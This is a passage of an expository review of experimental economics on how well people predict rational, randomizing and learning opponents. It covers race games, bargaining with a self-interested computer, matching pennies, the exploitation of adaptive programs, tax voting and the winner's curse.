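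Rampal had 74 students at Ohio State University play twelve practice rounds. The share who asked to go first fell from 78% in the first round to 3% in the last. He then mixed these students with 80 newcomers for eight rounds and told all players whether their opponent was experienced. In the first four of these rounds, experienced players asked to go first significantly more often against newcomers than against each other. All 15 times a mistake gave them a winning position as first player, they went on to win, so they weren't asking to go first out of generosity.

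The gamble was reasonable at first. In the first two rounds, experienced players who went first against newcomers earned 216 units on average, more than the 200 that a second player could guarantee. The formula above implies that the newcomers made mistakes in about 37% of these games, just over the threshold. After that, going second earned more, and experienced players requested the first move less often as the newcomers learned. Newcomers did not distinguish significantly between weak and strong opponents. As in the experiments that told people their opponent was clever, information about the opponent mattered mainly to people who already understood the game.

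Chess players in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory experiment passed more often against students, perhaps because they expected the students to be more generous or less able. Generosity can't explain the choices in Rampal's game, since only one player can win the larger prize.

In a second experiment, players had to judge their opponents' skill for themselves. Each player first played a version with 13 items against a computer, after reading that "the computer plays perfectly to win." The human chose who went first and could guarantee a win by going second and making no mistakes. Only 17% of the players in the practice group won in the first round, but 79% won by the eighth. Being told that the computer played perfectly was not enough for most of them to beat it at first, even though a correct forecast of its play would have shown why going first would lose.

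After each game against the computer, the practiced players saw how their next human opponent had done against it. They were more likely to ask to go first against someone who had lost, so they could infer weakness from a record of play and not only from the experimenter's description.

Errors again came mostly early in the game. In the first four practice rounds of the nine-item game, players made mistakes on about 35% of moves with eight items left, but only 2% with four left. Rampal found that a model in which people look only a limited number of moves ahead fits this pattern better than level-k or quantal response models. In the level-k model, only level-0 players would give up a certain win, and they would not do so mainly at the start.

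The same model offers a way to predict moves from losing positions. Players who were certain to lose against perfect play usually removed a single item. This keeps the opponent as far as possible from the end of the game, and mistakes are most likely when the end is far away. A forecaster who knows that an optimizer expects a fallible opponent could predict this move, even though all three possible moves lose against perfect play.

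### Bargaining with a self-interested computer

Bargaining, unlike race games, requires players to forecast what an opponent will accept. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) recorded what people looked at while they tried to make that forecast.

In one experiment, subjects bargained over a sum that shrank with each rejected offer. The first player proposed a division of about $5. If the second player rejected it, the second player proposed a division of $2.50. If the first player rejected that, the first player proposed a division of $1.25. If the second player rejected this last offer, neither got anything.

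Suppose both players want only money. In the last round, the second player will accept almost nothing, so the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25. In the second round, the first player will therefore accept about $1.25, which leaves the second player with the other $1.25. So in the first round the second player should accept $1.25, and the first player should offer that and keep $3.75.

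The computer screen hid the three amounts in boxes. Subjects could open a box as often as they liked by moving the cursor over it, but could see only one amount at a time. According to Crawford's *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (2006), when subjects bargained with each other, about 19% never looked at the second amount and 10% never looked at the third. They spent 60 to 75% of their looking time on the first amount, 20 to 30% on the second and only 5 to 10% on the third. They mostly moved from earlier rounds to later ones, the opposite of the order backward induction suggests. Subjects who looked more at the later amounts tended to make or accept offers closer to the equilibrium, although the link was weak.

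Offers averaged $2.11. To remove concerns about fairness and doubt about the other player, Johnson and colleagues told another group that they were bargaining with a computer that simulated a rational, self-interested player. After four rounds, they taught the same subjects backward induction, but not what to look at on the screen. The working-paper version (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues 1998) reports the average offers in each condition.

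| Opponent | Average offer | Excess over $1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | $2.11 | $0.86 |
| Rational computer | $1.84 | $0.59 |
| Rational computer, after training | $1.22 | −$0.03 |

Subjects who knew that the computer played only to maximize its earnings still gave away 59 cents more than necessary. Telling them this had removed about a third of the excess, and a lesson in backward induction removed the rest. Playing the computer barely changed the order in which subjects looked at the amounts, but after the lesson they looked at them in roughly the order that method requires.

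Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation caused most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness some of it. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, interprets the same evidence as a roughly even split between limited reasoning and the desire to punish unfair offers. The average offers favor Johnson and colleagues' conclusion. The 27-cent drop includes the effect of everything that changed when the computer replaced a person, including doubt about whether the other player could solve the game, so fairness alone may account for less than 27 cents.

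The causes are hard to separate partly because a shortsighted offer can look like a fair one. Crawford describes some subjects as looking only one round ahead. If such a player cares only about money and treats the second round as the last, they will expect the second player to be able to keep nearly all of the $2.50, so they will offer about that much, which is also an equal split of the $5. Nobody could tell this player from a generous one by the offer alone, but the record of which boxes they opened might show the difference.

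The effect of the lesson also calls for some caution. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, report that Johnson and colleagues paid the trained group only for identifying their equilibrium decisions, while the untrained subjects earned whatever they bargained for. So the trained subjects had a different goal as well as a better method. But the result does show that people can do the arithmetic needed to find a rational computer's minimum acceptable offer once they know how.

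Johnson and colleagues also had trained subjects bargain with untrained ones, and offers ended up about halfway between $2.11 and the equilibrium offer of $1.25. The equilibrium offer is best only if the other player will accept it, and untrained people often reject low offers, so someone who has learned backward induction still has to forecast how the other player will respond.

### Predicting the next move

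In race games and bargaining games, researchers mostly infer people's forecasts from their own choices. In another set of experiments, psychologists asked for the forecasts directly. In 2002, Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang had people play short games on a board with four cells. In one game, play starts in cell A. The first player can stay there, which ends the game, or move to B. The second player can then stay at B or move to C, and from C the first player can stay or move to D.

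| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Second player's points | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

At C, the first player would move to D to get 4 points instead of 1. A second player who compares only B and C will move to C, hoping for 4 points instead of 2, and will end up at D with 1. A second player who looks a step further will expect the move to D and stay at B. So the first player should leave A against the shortsighted opponent, to get 4 points, and stay at A against the farsighted one, to get 3.

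Hedden and Zhang's subjects predicted the second player's move before choosing their own. The opponents followed either a shortsighted or a farsighted rule. Most subjects first expected a shortsighted opponent, and those who faced a farsighted one changed their predictions only gradually.

Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young found a more favorable result in 2012 with simpler games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. Their subjects tended to expect farsighted play from the start, so they overestimated shortsighted opponents and chose worse moves against them. The depth of reasoning people expect from an opponent can therefore rise or fall with the kind of game.

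How the game is shown also matters. Ben Meijering and colleagues turned the four-cell game into a picture of a marble rolling down a series of slopes, with trapdoors that the players took turns controlling. The opponent was a computer programmed to get its own best marble. With this display, subjects chose correctly nearly all the time, even in games that required them to consider the computer's predictions of their own moves. Training that introduced one decision at a time also helped. Eye tracking showed that subjects generally looked forward through the game first and went back when they hit a problem, much like the novices in the race game, rather than starting at the last trapdoor.

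These successes are hard to compare with the weak results in the ring games. The marble game has only three decisions, the player can see all of them in one picture, and subjects play it many times. Correctly predicting a rational computer in this game shows that someone can follow a short chain of reasoning under good conditions. Most of Chen and colleagues' students, who got no feedback, failed on chains only slightly longer.

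### Errors when perfect play is known

Laboratory games are short and their prizes are small, but larger prizes don't seem to prevent failures of backward induction. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) found such failures in more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants play a game of successive moves that backward induction can solve.

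Chess is a harder test, with far more practiced players. The full game is still too large to solve, but programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. In 2016, Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan compared these solutions with moves from a huge collection of games by amateurs and Grandmasters. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the player's result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw.

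They measured a position's difficulty by the share of its legal moves that were blunders. If 9 of 10 moves throw away the win, the position is harder than one in which only 2 do. This measure predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. Stronger players blundered less on the whole, but in some positions they blundered more often than weaker ones.

The study measured people's own moves, not their predictions of a perfect opponent's moves, and the two can differ. A player may find a winning move by habit without being able to say how the opponent will reply. A forecaster may also fail to name a perfect player's move because several moves are equally good. When a position has only one good move, though, predicting a perfect player means finding that move, and people often blunder most in such positions.

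## Can people predict an opponent that randomizes or learns?

Nobody can reliably predict the individual choices of an opponent that randomizes well, but people can learn roughly how often it makes each choice. They can also learn to exploit many simple programs that adapt to them. The rules alone determine a perfect player's move from a winning position in a race game, but not a player's move in a game where each side gains only by outguessing the other.

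In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If a forecaster could deduce from the rules that a rational matcher shows heads, the opponent could too and would show tails. The matcher, foreseeing that, would do better with tails. The same argument applies if the deduction starts from tails, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with each player choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

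Against a player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability, no method of guessing can be right more than 50% of the time on average. In rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium mix is one third for each option, the limit is a third. In general, the highest possible accuracy is the probability of the most likely option. A forecaster can still get the probabilities right. Under the quadratic scoring rule, someone who reports a 50% chance of heads scores 0.75 whatever happens, while someone who is certain of heads scores 1 or 0, an average of 0.5.

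An optimizer does not always randomize, however. Choosing heads or tails with equal probability wins half the time on average, no matter how well the opponent forecasts. But a matcher who expects the opponent to show heads 60% of the time should always show heads, and anyone who knew of that belief could predict the choice with certainty. The ceiling on forecasting accuracy therefore applies when the optimizer thinks its opponent may forecast as well as it does.

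### Raising one payoff from 80 to 320

The probabilities themselves can be hard to predict. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), students played three versions of matching pennies once each. The table shows the earnings in cents in the even version, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
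| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

The other two versions changed only the row player's payoff of 80 in the Top–Left cell, to 320 or to 44. In equilibrium, the row player still chooses Top exactly half the time, although most people would expect the row player to choose it more often for a chance at 320.

Let *t* be the probability that the row player chooses Top. The column player earns 40*t* + 80(1 − *t*) on average from Left and 80*t* + 40(1 − *t*) from Right, and will randomize only if these are equal, which requires *t* = 1/2. The row player's payoffs don't appear in either formula, so changing one of them can't affect *t*. It changes the column player's mix instead. If ℓ is the probability that the column player chooses Left, the row player is indifferent when 320ℓ + 40(1 − ℓ) = 40ℓ + 80(1 − ℓ), which gives ℓ = 1/8. With 44 in place of 320, ℓ is 10/11.

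| Row player's payoff at Top–Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

With 25 players in each role, 24 row players chose Top when it offered a possible payoff of 320. Goeree and Holt conclude that the equilibrium prediction for the row player holds only by coincidence, when the payoffs are symmetric. The column players came close to their own equilibrium mix, probably without reasoning about indifference. They seem to have foreseen that the row players would go for the large payoff, and Right is the best response to Top.

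Both groups chose well, given what the other group did. At the observed percentages, Top earned an average of 84.8 cents in the 320 version and Bottom 73.6, while Right earned 78.4 and Left 41.6. An optimizer with accurate beliefs about these students would have chosen Top every time as row player and Right every time as column player. Like predicting 0 in a beauty contest among ordinary people, predicting the equilibrium mix of half Top and half Bottom would have been wrong, both about the students and about an optimizer facing them.

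The column players would mispredict an opponent that really played the equilibrium mix, expecting Top nearly always when it would come up only half the time. In a single round, the error would not lower their expected payoff, since Left and Right earn the same on average against an even mix. Over many rounds it could, because an opponent who noticed them always choosing Right could switch to Bottom.

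People keep favoring the option with the large payoff even after they gain experience. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs in which row players in a similar game still chose Top considerably more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) found that a quantal response model, like the one for the centipede game, explains such results very well if it also accounts for risk aversion.

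### Computers that play a fixed mix

Several experimenters have tested whether people notice an opponent's probabilities by having a computer, or a person following a prepared random sequence, play a fixed mix of options. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews three early experiments in which the opponent played its equilibrium mix and subjects did not know the mix. The subjects did not play their own equilibrium mix in return. They moved toward it only in a 1972 experiment by Fox, and only weakly. *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) found that a minority of subjects played in line with the equilibrium, while a larger number chose each option about equally often in the zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

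These results provide little evidence about how well people forecast. When a zero-sum game requires both players to randomize over two options and the opponent plays the equilibrium mix, both of the subject's options earn the same on average, so a subject who has worked out the exact probabilities has no reason to behave differently from one who has not.

Subjects can gain from an opponent whose mix departs from equilibrium. In another part of Fox's experiment, the computer chose its first option 60% of the time instead of the equilibrium 43%. Subjects' first option paid 6 if the computer chose its first option and −5 if it chose its second, while their second option paid −2 or 1. Against the 60% mix, the first option earned an average of 1.6 a round and the second lost 0.8. Subjects noticed the opportunity but didn't take full advantage of it, choosing the first option slightly more than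 half the time at the start and about 75% of the time by the end of 200 rounds.

Fox tested only one exploitable mix. Shachat and Swarthout (2003), in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, varied the mix across 102 students to find out how far an opponent must depart from equilibrium before people respond. The row player won 1 token from the column player if both chose Left, 2 if both chose Right, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses Left two thirds of the time. Each student played 200 rounds against a computer that chose Left with a fixed probability between 19% and 91%. The screen listed every past round, but the instructions called the opponent only a "decision maker".

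When the computer's mix was more than about 15 percentage points from equilibrium, students generally moved toward the best response and earned significantly more than the equilibrium payoff. In the last 100 rounds, about two thirds of them clearly favored the better option. All the row players did so when the computer chose Left more than 80% or less than 50% of the time.

Smaller departures are hard for anyone to detect. An opponent who chooses Left two thirds of the time will typically miss that rate by about 5 percentage points over 100 rounds by chance, so a record of 75% is weak evidence of a bias. Exploiting such a bias would also have gained little, since a row player who always chose Left against an opponent who chose Left 75% of the time would have earned an extra 0.08 tokens a round, less than one cent.

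A few students in the column role, who could only lose tokens or break even, missed much better opportunities by failing to exploit opponents who chose Left only about 30% of the time. Always choosing Left would have cut their average loss from 0.67 tokens a round to 0.30. Shachat and Swarthout explain such differences with a model in which players form beliefs partly at random. Each round, a player draws a new belief from a distribution based on the opponent's past choices and best-responds to it. Players differ in how quickly they discount older rounds. Wolff and Folli later explained inconsistent forecasts in much the same way.

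### Learning programs that people can lead

A program that learns reacts to what the subject does, so the subject can try to influence its next choice as well as predict it. Economists call this strategic teaching. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues studied it in *Rage Against the Machines* (2008) with more than 600 people, most of them over the internet. Each subject ran one of two firms for 40 rounds, choosing how much to produce, and a computer ran the other. Subjects knew that the computer followed a fixed algorithm, but not which one.

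The price fell as the two firms' total output rose. A firm that produced *q* while its rival produced *r* earned (108 − *q* − *r*) × *q*, as long as the total stayed below 109. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296. But if one firm reliably produces 54, the rival's best response is 27, and the first firm earns 1,458 while the rival earns 729.

The five programs followed these rules, with some randomness added to all but the reinforcement program, which already chose at random.

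| Program | How it chose its quantity |
|---|---|
| Best response | The best reply to the subject's last quantity |
| Fictitious play | The best reply to the record of all the subject's past quantities |
| Trial and error | Kept moving in the same direction while profits rose, and reversed when they fell |
| Reinforcement | Tended to repeat quantities that had earned it more |
| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round |

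The best-response program optimized only in a narrow sense, maximizing its profit for the current round on the assumption that the subject would repeat the last quantity. A subject who discovered this assumption could predict the program closely and also control it. In the main internet version, subjects produced an average of 52 and the program about 28, so subjects came close to the leader's position. They gained an advantage more slowly against fictitious play, because it responded to a longer record of their choices and each new choice affected it less.

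One subject earned more than steady leadership would have by producing roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42 in a repeating cycle. Producing 108 flooded the market, and the subject lost 108 points, but the program responded by producing nothing in the next round. The subject then earned 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638 as the program gradually raised its output again. This averaged 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle. The subject wrote "tried to trick him" after one game and "tricked him" after another.

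Dürsch and colleagues compared subjects with a simulated player that was given each program's next move in advance and played the best response to it, ignoring the effect on later rounds. People who had played before earned more than this player against the best-response, trial-and-error and reinforcement programs. Against these programs, a rough understanding of how the program would react was therefore more useful than an accurate forecast of its next move.

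The highest scores came against the reinforcement program, but mainly through luck. In the highest-scoring game, the program happened to settle on a quantity of about 10, and the subject took advantage of it.

Fictitious play is also easy to exploit in games of pure conflict. Suppose a fictitious-play program is the matcher in matching pennies. It counts how often the opponent has shown heads and tails, shows whichever is more common, and picks at random when the counts are equal. An opponent who keeps the same count and always shows the less common side wins every round when the counts differ and half the rounds when they are equal. These two cases alternate, so the opponent wins three rounds in four. According to Shachat and Swarthout's review, subjects in Messick's 1967 experiment earned substantially more than the equilibrium payoff against a fictitious-play program, and more still when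 the program remembered only the last five rounds.

### Learning programs that people cannot exploit

The imitation program was the exception in Dürsch and colleagues' experiment, earning more on average than the subjects who played against it. Subjects earned less than half as much against it as against the best-response, fictitious-play or trial-and-error programs, even though its rule is very predictable.

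Suppose both firms produce 36, and the subject then tries to take the lead by producing 54. The subject earns 972 in that round and the program earns 648. The program then copies the 54, the price falls to the cost of production, and both firms earn nothing. By producing 54 against a best-response program, the subject could have pushed its output down to 27. With the imitating program, both sides' profits fell over time.

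In *Unbeatable imitation*, three of the same researchers, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), proved that in symmetric two-player games, an opponent can keep taking money from an imitator only if the differences between the players' payoffs have the structure of rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors itself, a player who has just won with paper knows that the imitator will copy it, and so can win the next round with scissors, the one after with rock, and so on indefinitely. In games without that structure, imitation can be almost unbeatable even though it is just as predictable.

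Other programs are hard to exploit because their behavior changes only slightly. In a 2008 study, Shachat and Swarthout had pairs of students play each other for 23 rounds and then, without telling them, replaced each student's opponent with a program. One kind of program learned by reinforcement from the payoffs of the options it chose, and the other also learned from what the unchosen options would have earned. Both gradually adjusted the probability of choosing each option, and the students neither detected nor exploited the changes.

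The programs tracked the students' choices more closely than the students tracked the programs' choices, but they responded too weakly to profit from it. When one student chose the same option in every round, the program chose the best response only about 70% of the time. The programs did not earn significantly more than people in the same role in any of the six comparisons.

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 subjects play 100 rounds against a fictitious play program and 100 against an "Influence" program, which also accounted for how its own past choices affected the human's next one. Subjects knew that they were playing against an algorithm that adapted to them.

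Both roles in the game had the same expected payoff in equilibrium and the same highest possible payoff, 100 points. In equilibrium, players in the first role choose the option that can earn 100 points two thirds of the time, while players in the second role choose theirs one third of the time. Players in the first role earned more against fictitious play than against the Influence program. Players in the second role earned about the same against both.

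An experiment in which people played each other suggests why. Players in the second role chose the tempting option 45 to 48% of the time instead of a third, and only 15% of them earned more than their opponents. Like Goeree and Holt's row players, they were drawn to their own highest payoff, but here the opponent had 100 rounds to exploit this. In computer simulations, even identical learning programs earned different amounts in the two roles. A person's success against a learning program can therefore depend on their role as well as their forecasting skill.

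### How often do people exploit computer players?

March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and found that people often learn to exploit them, even when the programs adapt to people's choices and people know little about the programs in advance. For example, programs that use best response or fictitious play lose to people who learn to lead them.

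People seem able to exploit only programs with particular weaknesses. The adaptive programs that people exploited most clearly predicted the human's next choice from past ones, without accounting for the possibility that the human might be steering them. The Influence program accounted for this slightly, and players in the favored role earned less against it. Simple programs can also resist exploitation. Imitation uses only the last round's results, and in matching pennies a program can choose by flipping a fair coin.

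The 90 experiments are also a poor sample of the opponents people might face. March notes that about half of them used programs that played some kind of equilibrium strategy, usually to hold one side of the game constant. Few were designed to study how people's strategic behavior changes when they play computers instead of other people. In two experiments with continuous trading, where buyers and sellers could make and accept offers at any time, sophisticated programs outperformed people. The review also predates most research on how language models play repeated games.

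March suggests that programs trained through self-play may be closer to the equilibrium players in these experiments than to the simple learners, since such training converges to equilibrium in some games. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent at equilibrium cannot lose on average, whatever a forecaster learns about it. An opponent near equilibrium can still have weaknesses, but Shachat and Swarthout's students mostly failed to profit from departures of less than 15 points from equilibrium, even after 100 rounds of practice.

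People also did better with practice against the programs they could lead. In Dürsch and colleagues' experiment, first-time players averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit against the best-response and fictitious-play programs. Players who returned for another 40 rounds earned more than the equilibrium profit against both.

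## Do people foresee how others adapt to new rules or act on private information?

People can learn to predict an adaptive opponent by playing it many times, but someone who wants to change the rules has to predict the reaction in advance, which people do badly. In one large experiment, students expected new payoffs to change other people's behavior only about half as much as they did. People also often overlook what another player's action reveals about what that player knows, even when the player is a program whose rule they have read.

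### Voting on a tax

In a prisoners' dilemma, a tax that falls mainly on players who defect, or cheat the other player, can make cooperation the better choice. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, tested whether people would vote for such a tax. The tax took 1 point from players who cooperated and 4 from players who defected, and three points were worth a dollar. They call the taxed version the Harmony Game. Both games are symmetric, so the table gives only one player's points.

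| Player's choice | Dilemma, other cooperates | Dilemma, other defects | Harmony, other cooperates | Harmony, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Defect | 11 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff, but it also turns the dilemma into the Harmony Game, where cooperating is dominant. Two rational players who want only money would earn 8 points each in that game. In the dilemma, where defecting is dominant, they would earn only 5 each. Anyone who expects others to follow their incentives should therefore vote for the tax.

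The subjects, 768 students at Berkeley and Brown, played five rounds of one game, each against a different person, then five more rounds of either the same game or the other one. For 240 students, a computer picked the second game at random, which showed how people behave in each game when nobody has chosen it. The other 528 voted on it. In some sessions the majority decided, and in others the computer used one randomly selected student's vote.

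Of the students who voted, 54% made the mistake of choosing the dilemma. Students who played the Harmony Game cooperated 96% of the time and earned an average of 7.7 points a round, while those in the dilemma cooperated 23% of the time and earned 5.9.

Half of the students who played the Harmony Game first and read about a subsidy instead of a tax still voted for the dilemma, so neither habit nor a dislike of taxes explains the vote.

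### Forecasts of how others would change

Before learning the result of the vote, 408 students forecast how often other people would cooperate in each game. Their forecasts averaged 44% in the dilemma and 78% in the Harmony Game, a gap of 34 percentage points. In the groups whose game the computer had picked, the actual gap was 76 points for students who had started with the dilemma and 63 points for those who had started with the Harmony Game. The gap would be 100 points between two optimizers who want only money.

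The students expected too much cooperation in the dilemma and too little in the Harmony Game, even when they had just played five rounds of one of the games.

Suppose a player expects others to cooperate with probability *b* in the dilemma and *h* in the Harmony Game, and intends to take the dominant option in both. Defecting in the dilemma earns 5 + 6*b* points on average and cooperating in the Harmony Game earns 2 + 6*h*, so the Harmony Game is better only if *h* exceeds *b* by more than 50 percentage points. With the students' average forecasts, the dilemma looks better, at 7.7 points against 6.7. With the actual rates in the groups that started with the dilemma, the Harmony Game is better, at 7.5 against 6.0. Many students therefore voted sensibly given their inaccurate forecasts.

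Cautious reporting may account for part of the forecasting error, because Danz and colleagues found that people's stated beliefs drift toward the middle of the scale. But the forecasts were consistent with how students voted, since those who voted for the dilemma expected a smaller rise in cooperation, about 20 points, than the other students did.

To test whether the forecasts caused the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students. Each student would play against a computer that cooperated as often as certain earlier groups had, with two groups for each game. The students themselves had to defect in the dilemma and cooperate in the Harmony Game. Before voting, half of them saw figures from one group per game, where 50% had cooperated in both games. The other half saw figures from the remaining groups, where 17% had cooperated in the dilemma and 83% in the Harmony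 Game.

In the first half, 76% voted for the dilemma, compared with about 42% in the second. Since the opponent was a computer, concern for another person's earnings can't explain these votes. The students who saw 50% in both games had some reason to think the tax changed little. The other students' forecasts are more surprising, because they had seen a gap of 66 points but forecast a gap of only 36.

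Some students may not have foreseen even their own reaction to the new game. Dal Bó and colleagues compared each student's vote with their forecast and their most recent choice, and estimated that about a third voted as if they would keep making the same choice in the new game. The estimate is imprecise because the researchers inferred it from votes rather than asking students what they themselves planned to do.

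The level-k model only partly explains the votes. A level-1 player thinks others choose at random in both games, and so votes for the dilemma. A level-2 player expects others to take the dominant option, and so votes for the Harmony Game. But a level-1 player would expect no change in cooperation, whereas most students who voted for the dilemma expected some. The students also played a beauty contest at the end, and the numbers they chose were unrelated to their votes.

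Experience helped. In sessions where students voted again before every round, support for the dilemma fell from 51% to 28% over five votes. About three quarters of the students who still chose the dilemma in the last vote had played both games, and most of them had seen a large enough difference in cooperation between the two to justify switching.

Rule-makers may be able to design reforms that win support even when people mispredict how others will adapt. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) had people vote between an inefficient status quo and one of several reforms. Only 27.5% supported a reform that resembled an ordinary corrective tax. Support rose to 41.7% when the reform also included "priority incentives", which make a reform attractive even to voters who expect others' behavior to change little. A reform with only priority incentives won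 70%. The increases came mostly from people with biased forecasts.

### Buying a company from an owner who knows its value

A rational player's action can also reveal information. In a problem that William Samuelson and Max Bazerman described in 1985, a buyer makes a single offer for a company. The company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more than that to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value. The owner sells if the offer is at least as high as the company's value to the owner.

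A buyer who offers 60 loses an average of 15 on each purchase, because the owner will accept only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner. These companies are worth an average of 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer. The offer looks fair because the average across all companies is 50 for the owner and 75 for the buyer, so both seem to gain.

The buyer loses money on average at any price above 0. If the owner accepts an offer of *B*, the company is worth an average of *B*/2 to the owner and 3*B*/4 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of *B*/4. The best offer is therefore 0, but most people offer between 50 and 75. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which buyers lose money because they win mainly when the item is worth less than they thought.

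The owner in this problem is about as easy to forecast as a rational player can be, since the owner sells whenever the price is high enough. The buyer's mistake could still come from not thinking about the owner. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) tested this by removing the owner. Subjects saw 100 cards with the values 0 to 99, which the computer then shuffled and turned face down. Each subject named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the subject paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise nothing happened.

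Average bids ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. They were lower than the usual offers to an owner but still well above 0.

Charness and Levin then tried easier versions of the problem. In one, half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. Any bid between those values costs more than 0 without winning any additional cards, so only 0 and 99 make sense. A bid of 99 has an equal chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99, an average loss of about 25. To check whether people had avoided bidding 0 out of boredom, they ran another version with values from 20 to 119, in which the best bid was 40 and earned a small profit. A separate group chose among coin-flip lotteries with the same gains and losses as four of the bids in the two-value game.

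| Version | Best choice | Share of choices that were best |
|---|---|---|
| Cards worth 0 to 99 | Bid 0 | 8–40% |
| Cards worth 20 to 119 | Bid 40 | 2–3% |
| Cards worth 0 or 99 | Bid 0 | 30–59% |
| Cards worth 20 or 119 | Bid 20 | 49–58% |
| Lotteries matching 0 or 99 | The lottery matching a bid of 0 | 85% |
| Lotteries matching 20 or 119 | The lottery matching a bid of 20 | 75% |

The second row is a harsh test, because a bid slightly above or below 40 costs the bidder very little. But more than 80% of these bids were too high, and the average bids of 63 and 68 were high enough to lose money.

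In the two-value games, people mostly avoided the pointless bids in between, so they could rule out dominated options, but many then took the bad gamble. The lotteries show that few people like this gamble when they recognize it as one. To recognize it in the card game, they have to work out the result of each bid in each case, and they seem to go wrong at this step. More detailed instructions with worked examples raised the share of zero bids.

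Thirty rounds of practice with each set of cards changed little. The feedback is confusing, because a bid of 60 that wins a card makes a profit about a third of the time. Subjects also tended to lower their bids after a loss and raise them again after a round in which they won no card.

One theory of the winner's curse, called cursed equilibrium, holds that people correctly predict how often others will accept an offer but ignore the link between acceptance and value. A buyer who makes this mistake expects to win with probability *B*/100 and to gain 75 − *B*, and so bids 37.5. That is close to the average bid for cards worth 0 to 99, if we treat the cards as if they were an owner. But the theory fails in the two-value game, where it predicts that buyers will bid 0, but between 41% and 70% of bids were higher. The same buyer would expect any bid below 99 to win half the time, so would see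 no reason to bid more than 0, and would think 99 too much to bid for something worth about 74 on average.

### Bidding against one's own past strategy

In *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) object that people may think differently when they face an opponent, and that Charness and Levin had no human seller for comparison. They instead tested the winner's curse in an auction with two bidders. Each bidder receives a private number from 0 to 10, and the item is worth the higher of the two numbers to both. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

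The solution is to bid one's own number. Bidding less is dominated, because it can only lose an item that would have cost no more than it was worth. If nobody bids less than their number, bidding more adds a win only when the other player's bid lies between one's own number and one's own bid. The price is then at least as high as both players' numbers, so the extra win earns nothing at best.

Players can lose money by bidding more than their own number, but doing so is still tempting. A player whose number is 5 can work out that the higher of the two numbers will average about 6.4, and may bid that much. If an opponent whose number is 3 has bid 6, the player wins and pays 6 for something worth 5.

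Students at Ohio State University played this auction eleven times, once with each number, without feedback. They then played eleven more rounds against a computer that used their earlier bids. If the computer drew a 3, it bid whatever the student had bid with a 3. A student who had overbid throughout now faced an opponent known to overbid, and could do no better than to bid the number they drew.

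In the main version, 25 of the 62 students overbid in most of the first eleven rounds. Against the computer, 14 of them kept overbidding and only 6 switched to bidding their number or less. The 14 did not lower their bids overall, and they gave up an average of about $2.80 each. Forgetting their earlier bids can't be the main cause, because 10 of 18 overbidders kept overbidding in another version that showed students those bids on the screen.

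In a third version, nobody could bid below their own number. This rule should have removed any reason to overbid, yet the average size of the overbids was almost the same. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs about opponents probably don't cause the winner's curse.

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) dispute that conclusion in *A Comment on “Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?”*. They argue that it rests on a misuse of theory and that belief-based models are compatible with some of the results. Ivanov and colleagues also concede that a fixed rule of thumb, such as bidding the item's average value given one's own number, could make people in every version act as if they held mistaken beliefs.

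### Votes that matter only in some cases

Voters can face the same difficulty as bidders. Suppose someone draws a ball from a jar with seven red balls and three blue ones, and you and two computers vote on its color. You win a prize if the majority is right. The computers can see the ball. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each has a 50% chance of voting blue.

The best vote is blue, even though the ball is probably red. Your vote makes a difference only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. The majority is right 92.5% of the time if you vote blue, compared with 77.5% if you vote red.

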